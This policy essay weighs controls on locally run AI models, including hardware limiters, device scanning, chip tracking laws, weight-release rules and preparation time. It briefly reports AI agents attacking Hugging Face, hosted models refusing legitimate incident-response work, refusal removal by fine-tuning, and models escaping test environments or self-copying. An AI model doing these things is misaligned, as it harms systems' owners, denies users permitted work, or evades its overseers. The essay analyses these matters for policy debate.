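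### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to deter cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards, because miners were buying so many that gamers couldn't get them. In February 2021, it launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected ether mining and roughly halved mining speed. The chip, its firmware and its driver checked one another to prevent owners from removing the limiter. In May, Nvidia added the limiter to new units of several other cards, but did not limit cards already sold.

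The limiter began to fail within weeks, when Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that disabled it on some computers. By August 2021 miners had recovered about 70% of the normal speed. In May 2022, about 15 months after the first card with the limiter went on sale, the mining company NiceHash said it had restored full speed. That September, Ethereum, the network behind ether, switched to a system that needs no mining, and Nvidia soon dropped the limiter.

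Nvidia's mining limiter made its cards less attractive to miners for several months without hurting gamers. Ether mining was an easy target because every miner had to perform the same known calculation, whereas people can run language models in many formats with many programs. A limiter that slowed all AI would also make the cards worse for gamers, because Nvidia's own DLSS software runs a neural network to sharpen the picture in games.

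Halving a card's speed also matters more to a miner than to an offender who wants advice or a few images from an AI model. The miner's income falls by half while the electricity bill stays about the same. The offender would just wait longer, since a card that generates 112 tokens per second would still generate 56.

Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in data centers whose operators cooperated, but that nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to hide. Even without evasion, 95% is too low for consumer hardware. If one in 1,000 of 35 million cards were running a forbidden workload and the software were wrong 5% of the time, it would correctly flag about 33,000 cards and wrongly flag about 1.75 million. It would also detect only the type of computation, but when local inference is harmful, the reason is usually the request.

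Manufacturers could more easily restrict how fast a graphics card exchanges data with other cards. This would hinder training a model on hundreds of cards, although Ansari notes that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. The restriction wouldn't affect a model that fits on one card.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

Software on the device would have to look at the content to judge what someone is doing with a model. In August 2021, Apple announced on-device software that would look for images of child sexual abuse. An iPhone would compare each photo with a database of known abuse images before uploading it to iCloud, Apple's online storage. Apple could examine the matching photos only after about 30 matches, and an employee would check them before the company reported anyone. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given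 account at less than one in a trillion per year.

The plan had serious protections. It applied only to photos being uploaded to iCloud, and the database was to contain only images that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied. But security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that a government could later order Apple to search for other material, such as political images. Apple promised to refuse. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted a version of the matching software from existing iPhones and made unrelated images that the software treated as the same. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final and that a second check on its servers would catch such errors.

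Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, Apple's director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, made largely the same arguments as the plan's critics, writing that scanning everyone's stored data would create new openings for data thieves and that searching for one type of content could lead to mass surveillance.

Scanning for misuse of local models would be more intrusive than the image scanning Apple withdrew. Local use involves no upload that could trigger a check, so the software would have to inspect private conversations and files that never leave the machine. It also couldn't rely on a database of known images, because a model's output is new each time. Scanning for known model weights would be less intrusive, but quantizing or fine-tuning a model changes the file, so an exact match would fail.

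Apple kept a feature that detects nudity in children's messages, blurs the picture and warns the child, but does not notify Apple. So people seem to object less to software that checks content on the device if it reports to nobody. Such software can protect a willing user, but an offender could turn it off or use another computer.

### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling, is the closest American legislators have come to requiring controls like these. It would originally have covered some gaming cards. The House version defined the covered products by their export-control class, regardless of who uses them (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). That class includes the RTX 4090 (PC Gamer, *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high-end GPUs*) and the RTX 5090 (Tom's Hardware, *U.S.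 inks bill to force geo-tracking tech*).

Later drafts removed them. In July 2025 a draft on the House Rules Committee website allowed the Commerce Secretary to narrow the definition to products marketed for AI data centers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June for the annual defence bill, excludes products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". This is essentially the market test from the export controls, so an RTX 5090 would be exempt even though it is faster than some covered chips.

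Huizenga's text would also have no effect on a chip inside the United States, because it would require a security mechanism only on chips that go to or move within foreign countries. The mechanism could be a location check, an on-site inventory or a trusted company's confirmation that it still has the chips. The text doesn't direct the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch or any physical change to the hardware. The Secretary could keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and could require stronger mechanisms later.

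In December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, with what Eastland's sources called minimal changes. The Senate's version of that bill had already included the Act in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Act was not yet law, and Congress had not released the final wording. But the defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the Act will probably pass too.

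Nvidia has already started doing some of what the Act would require. Eastland reports that it will now make foreign companies that rent out its AI chips install software that can report the chips' location, although an industry group Nvidia belongs to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. This is evidence that tracking works for a few large customers whose machines are always connected, but it doesn't show that tracking would work for gamers.

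### How many devices would have to comply

Built-in controls would stop a determined user only if nearly every suitable device in the world had them, because running a model at home takes just one machine without them. If 99% of the graphics cards sold in a year complied with a rule requiring controls, 350,000 would not, and at 99.99% compliance 3,500 would not. These totals leave out older cards and any that foreign manufacturers make without the controls.

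For large-scale training, by contrast, a control is useful even if it covers most data-center chips but not all. A developer who lost 99% of its chips would need 25 years for a training run that used to take three months.

Partial compliance would still stop some people at home. Suppose one in 100,000 of the 35 million card owners would use a local model to do serious harm, and a control stops the less determined half of those 350 people. It would burden about 200,000 other owners for each of the 175 people it stopped. Both assumptions are guesses, but that burden would be hard to justify for preventing fraud, which banks and police can fight in other ways. Most people would probably accept it if any of the 175 would otherwise have killed a million people.

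### When a catastrophe might justify surveillance

Nick Bostrom considered that extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. For example, physics might have allowed people to build nuclear weapons from household materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to use them, and punishing them afterwards would be too late. Bostrom suggests that preventing this might require the ability to watch everyone almost continuously and intervene before they act.

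Bostrom does not claim that any existing technology lets one person devastate civilization, and he acknowledges that worldwide surveillance to prevent this could also help a tyrant stay in power. He sets a very high threshold for devastation, which must be at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. No evidence so far shows that a model on a home computer gives one person the power to cause that much harm. A model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus might come close, but the only large laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices. Bostrom's argument therefore doesn't justify scanning personal devices now, but it is a reason to keep testing what local models can do, because a worldwide monitoring system would take years to build.

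Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the danger is much closer, but they fear the training of a superhuman AI more than the misuse of existing models. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they propose that nobody be allowed to own more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They chose such a low number because nobody knows how little computing power would be enough to train a superhuman AI, and they expect a single mistake to kill everyone. Their limit is half the one that Scher and colleagues at the same institute later put in their draft treaty.

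If inspectors measured speed, 19 RTX 5090 cards would exceed a limit of eight H100s. That limit would affect a few enthusiasts and small companies, and not ordinary gamers. But eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, enough to run a 4-bit version of GLM-5.2, which has considerable hacking ability. So even one of the strictest proposals for controlling hardware would let people run that model unobserved.

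*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes limiting the computing used to run AI as well as to train it. Aguirre wants manufacturers to build the limits into specialised AI chips, using security features like those in phones, and considers this feasible because so few companies make such chips. That reason is much weaker for consumer hardware, because almost any recent computer can run some model.

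Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, would exempt consumer devices from hardware controls. In a January 2025 essay, he wrote that if legal liability for AI developers proved insufficient, he would favor a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. Each signature would cover all machines at once, so the bodies couldn't shut down a single country or company. Buterin argued that aiming for less than 100% avoids putting spy chips or kill switches in people's laptops. His plan could delay the training of more dangerous models but wouldn't affect models people have already downloaded.

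Sastry and colleagues mainly discuss rules for data centers, which they warn could reduce privacy and concentrate power. Both dangers would be greater with controls on personal devices.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want to prevent such controls by law. In April 2025, Montana's governor signed the first state "right to compute" act. It treats restrictions on privately owning or using "computational resources for lawful purposes" as a potential infringement of property rights and free expression. State and local governments may impose such restrictions only when they are "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. That interest must be of the highest order and impossible to achieve by less restrictive measures.

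The act's examples of such interests include preventing fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centers, such as noise. Operators of critical infrastructure that AI controls must also have a risk management plan. Since the act protects only lawful purposes, Montana can still prosecute someone who makes child abuse images on a private computer.

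Legislators in other states have introduced similar bills, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative organisation that drafts laws for states to copy, has published a model version. These acts can't block a federal law, so Congress could still require trackers in gaming cards. But if Montana wanted to register the cards, a court could ask whether a less restrictive measure would protect the public equally well. That question is close to the one in the fourth premise. The state would probably lose if its case rested on harms that people can already cause with one card.

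## Controls on releasing weights, and preparation for their spread

A government that leaves personal devices alone can still influence which models reach them and how much damage those models can do. It can try to stop developers from publishing dangerous weights. It can also accept that the weights will spread, and use the months before they do to prepare. If either approach works well enough, the fourth premise holds, because these measures would handle the remaining risk better than control of personal devices would.

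### Before the weights are public

A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, so most proposals focus on the period before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks (alignment means that a model does what its developers intend). In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, he says the tests should cover every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

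An open-weight model needs a harder test than a hosted one. Users can remove its refusals and train it further, so testers have to do the same. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and found it still weaker than its hosted model o3. But a developer runs such tests once, before release, and people can keep improving their copies for years afterward.

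A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights. According to the Atlantic Council, Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Eleven days may be enough to notice an obvious problem, but not to secure a hospital's network. A six-month delay would help much more, but few developers would choose one voluntarily, because a competitor might publish something better in the meantime.

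None of this helps if somebody steals the weights. At one gigabit per second, copying Kimi K3's 1.5 terabytes would take a little over three hours, and copying a 27-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits would take about two minutes. Developers can limit how fast data leaves their servers, so that copying a large model takes weeks and they have time to notice. A foreign government that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, but an angry employee might put it on a file-sharing network, where Meta's first Llama model ended up in 2023.

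Liability works less directly, by making developers pay for harm they could have foreseen. Gomes points out that it gives commercial companies an incentive to be careful but does little about non-commercial misuse. A victim would also have to show which model the offender used, and fraud reports rarely identify it. The threat of a lawsuit probably matters most to a large developer deciding whether to publish weights, and hardly at all to a hobbyist who uploads an altered copy under a false name.

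### What European law requires

The EU AI Act has lighter rules for open-weight models unless they pose systemic risk. A provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation that other providers must prepare for regulators and for companies that build on their models. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

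This exemption ends when the model poses systemic risk. The provider then has the same duties as the provider of a closed model. It must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act does not forbid the provider to publish the weights afterwards. The Commission can demand that a provider withdraw or recall a model, though existing copies would remain.

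These rules probably cover the largest Chinese models. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites Epoch AI's estimate that their training took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the Californian one. Models that fit on a gaming card are mostly too small to be covered. A model with 27 billion parameters would need to train on about 62 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, though a distilled model would need fewer because the larger model's training also counts.

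Gomes identifies another gap. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, and the Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than that. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier fine-tuning example, the threshold is about 500,000 times the computation used for fine-tuning.

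### Export controls and bans

Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Two plausible chokepoints before publication are the chips that foreign developers need for training and their access to the hosted models they distill. Amodei supports restricting both. He expects chip controls to hamper the training of models outside the reach of American law, and expects a crackdown on large-scale distillation to make it harder for Chinese developers to stay within a few months of the frontier.

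Controlling publication is harder. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted published weights. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would destroy open access. It adds that such controls do little about misuse at home. They would not apply, for example, to an American who used an American model on a laptop to defraud other Americans, because nothing would have been exported.

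A government could go further and ban open-weight models. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what such a ban would look like, whether a government could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The answers depend on which act the government forbids:

- A ban on publishing applies to developers in that country and leaves foreign ones free to continue.
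- A ban on hosting applies to the country's model hubs, and users can turn to a foreign hub or to each other.
- A ban on use applies to everyone, and to enforce it officials would have to find out what people run on their own machines.

A ban on use would therefore require the monitoring of personal devices that exclusion is meant to avoid. A narrower ban might only prohibit companies from using certain models, and auditors could check compliance. Amodei mentions reports in July 2026 that some American officials were considering this for Chinese models. He objects that it would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning them.

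Any of these bans would also make other countries more dependent. A Brazilian ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government does, whereas users of Anthropic's Fable 5 lost access overnight in June.

American courts might also object. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. When American officials license speech, those protections normally include clear criteria, a prompt decision and access to a court. Requiring a developer to pass a published test would fit them better than letting an official refuse without explanation.

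### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The release of Kimi K3 made this dispute urgent. On 22 July more than 200 startups wrote to the American government to oppose an outright ban, according to The Indian Express's *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Larger companies followed two days later with their own letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had about 25 signatories at first and more than 70 within days. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that it had 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI.

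Many of the signatories earn money from local models. They include Nvidia, AMD, Dell and Lenovo, which sell the hardware, as well as Hugging Face and the makers of Ollama and LM Studio.

The companies admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer cannot control a published model and modified versions are hard to trace. They still argue against prohibition, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that outside researchers can examine an open model and find its weaknesses, while a closed model may fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

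Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied that it had "never advocated for a ban", and he agreed that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. But he disputed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. (Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest too.)

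Neither side wants a ban, and both want models evaluated. They differ mainly over what should happen before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. The companies want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is reasonable for a hosted model, which its provider can withdraw after the first serious incident, but poor for published weights, because thousands of people may have copies by the time the harm is demonstrated. Mandatory testing works better for published weights, and it doesn't require anyone to assume that open models are worse.

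The best evidence for the companies' argument about defenders comes from Hugging Face that month, when its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events after the break-in. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), hosted models blocked the work, so staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own infrastructure. It did in hours what would usually take days, and the analysis didn't send the stolen passwords and keys in the logs outside the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack.

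The attackers in this case were OpenAI's own agents, mostly running an unreleased model, so keeping weights private did not prevent the attack. But Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could also verify incident responders in advance and relax the filters for them, although the responders would then have to send the logs to another company. The case also provides little evidence about biology, because it involves hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

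### Chinese laboratories

An American rule on publishing weights would currently do little to delay the spread of capable models. The Atlantic Council reports that the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories since 2025. In July 2026 the best Western one was Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, and it trailed the Chinese leaders. If the United States had blocked Inkling, users could have downloaded a better model from China. The rule would matter only if an American company wanted to publish a model stronger than the Chinese ones.

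A Chinese rule would have a much larger effect. It would leave Western open-weight models as the best available, and might also slow their development, since Inkling's developers used Kimi K2.5 in part of its training.

Until recently, Chinese policy firmly favoured open release. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). A few days later, Alibaba, which had kept its largest models closed since late 2025, promised to publish one. Openness has also won Chinese companies many users abroad. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* estimates that Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of the tokens processed in mid-2026 by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models.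 Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) compares China's approach of giving away the weights and selling the technology around them to Huawei's strategy in telecommunications.

Then, on 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on AI models. Under the draft, exporting a model's weights would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached this by 20 October.
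- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The draft would ban some exports altogether. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, these include AI that is very successful at producing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping from test environments or copying itself. China's commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse by "non-state actors or malicious entities", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

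If China applied that prohibition to new open-weight models, it would be close to the capability condition Amodei wants, and Z.ai might be unable to publish a model much better at hacking than GLM-5.3. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rules take effect. The ministry has also promised automatic licences for open-source development, and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* says these would let exports proceed once the company registers them. Colville therefore asks whether the controls will amount to little more than paperwork. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of open models but has chosen not to for now.

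The ministries took comments until 15 November. Models that fit on a gaming card are far too small to fall under the two numerical conditions. The conditions might still slow those models' progress by taking away the large open-weight models used to train them.

### Using the lag to prepare

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Chinese laboratories illustrate the first problem. The paper recommends adaptation alongside control, and defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability.

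They group the measures by whether they help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For example, the threat of prison may avoid a cyberattack on a hospital by deterring the attacker. If the attacker tries anyway, up-to-date software may keep them out, and if they get in, backups let the hospital restore its records.

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* treats a capability's wide availability as the deadline for preparing. Toner calls the time between the first models with a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can get ready. She thinks indefinite restriction would fail because terrorists need a fixed level of capability, which keeps getting cheaper. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Eventually officials would have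 to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

Toner favours limited restrictions that delay wide access, because they lengthen the buffer. She also favours better forecasts of dangerous capabilities, because they start the buffer sooner. She admits that preparation may fail if AI advances very fast, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

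By the estimates given earlier, the buffer for hacking is 4 to 7 months for open-weight models of any size and 6 to 15 months for those that fit on a gaming card.

### Repairing software

Suppose a new hosted model can find software flaws that earlier models missed. Defenders have to use it to find the flaws, developers have to write and test patches, and every owner has to install them, all before the buffer ends.

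Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, gives makers 90 days to produce a repair before it publishes the details. Users then need time to install the repair. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and that about 8% were still unfixed after a year. The table combines these figures, assuming that defenders find the flaw on the first day and the software's maker uses all 90 days.

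| Buffer | Time left to install the repair | Systems still open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | Nearly all |
| 5 months | 2 months | About half |
| 6 months | 3 months | Less than half |
| 15 months | 1 year | About 8% |

Most systems would be safe in time under the longest estimate for a gaming card, but most would not be under the shortest estimate for large open-weight models, which is 4 months. Many makers fix flaws in less than 90 days, but defenders won't find every flaw on the first day.

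Security patches can also help attackers. GLM-5.3 could already turn Firefox's published patches into working attacks before users received the update. Such attacks leave no buffer, and the only defence is to shorten the time between publishing a patch and installing it, for example with automatic updates. Old hospital equipment that no longer receives updates would have to come off the network.

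### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order pieces of DNA from a company. The company can compare the order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work just as well whether the customer got advice from a hosted model, a model on a laptop or a textbook. But they are only effective if nearly every supplier does them and the software recognises dangerous sequences that someone has altered to avoid detection.

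Screening software can improve fairly quickly. Researchers led by Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software missed many of them. They then spent about ten months quietly working with the suppliers to develop and distribute a fix. The fixed software still missed a few percent.

Rules take longer to put in place. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the government to develop screening standards. The requirement to use suppliers that follow them was due to take effect 18 months later, in April 2025, and applied only to buyers with federal research money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the standards.

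A 15-month buffer would therefore have been long enough for the software repair but not for the rule, and a buffer of 4 to 7 months would have been too short for either. Partial adoption also helps less with screening than with software repairs. Each hospital that installs a repair is safer even if its neighbours don't, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

Nobody knows when the buffer for biology starts. Toner thought it had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. The later laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices, so she may have put the start too early. But the rules take longer to put in place than the buffer is likely to last, so work on them has to begin before the buffer does if they are to be ready in time.

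### If one developer refuses to cooperate

Restrictions on release fail if one major developer ignores them. If Moonshot AI, for example, published a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, every other developer would only have delayed the danger by keeping similar models private. This is why Amodei says testing has to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would be in danger too.

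Preparation can still work if a developer doesn't cooperate with release controls, because a repaired server resists an attack whichever model the attacker uses, but there may be less time to prepare. There would be no time if the first developer to reach a dangerous capability published the weights immediately. That hasn't happened with hacking, because the developers that publish the weights of their best models have been months behind those that don't.

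Preparing for the spread of weights depends on people such as hospital administrators and DNA suppliers rather than on the owners of personal computers. Some administrators and suppliers will not cooperate either, and a supplier may be in another country. But there are far fewer of them than computer owners, and a government can inspect those within its borders without looking at anyone's private files.
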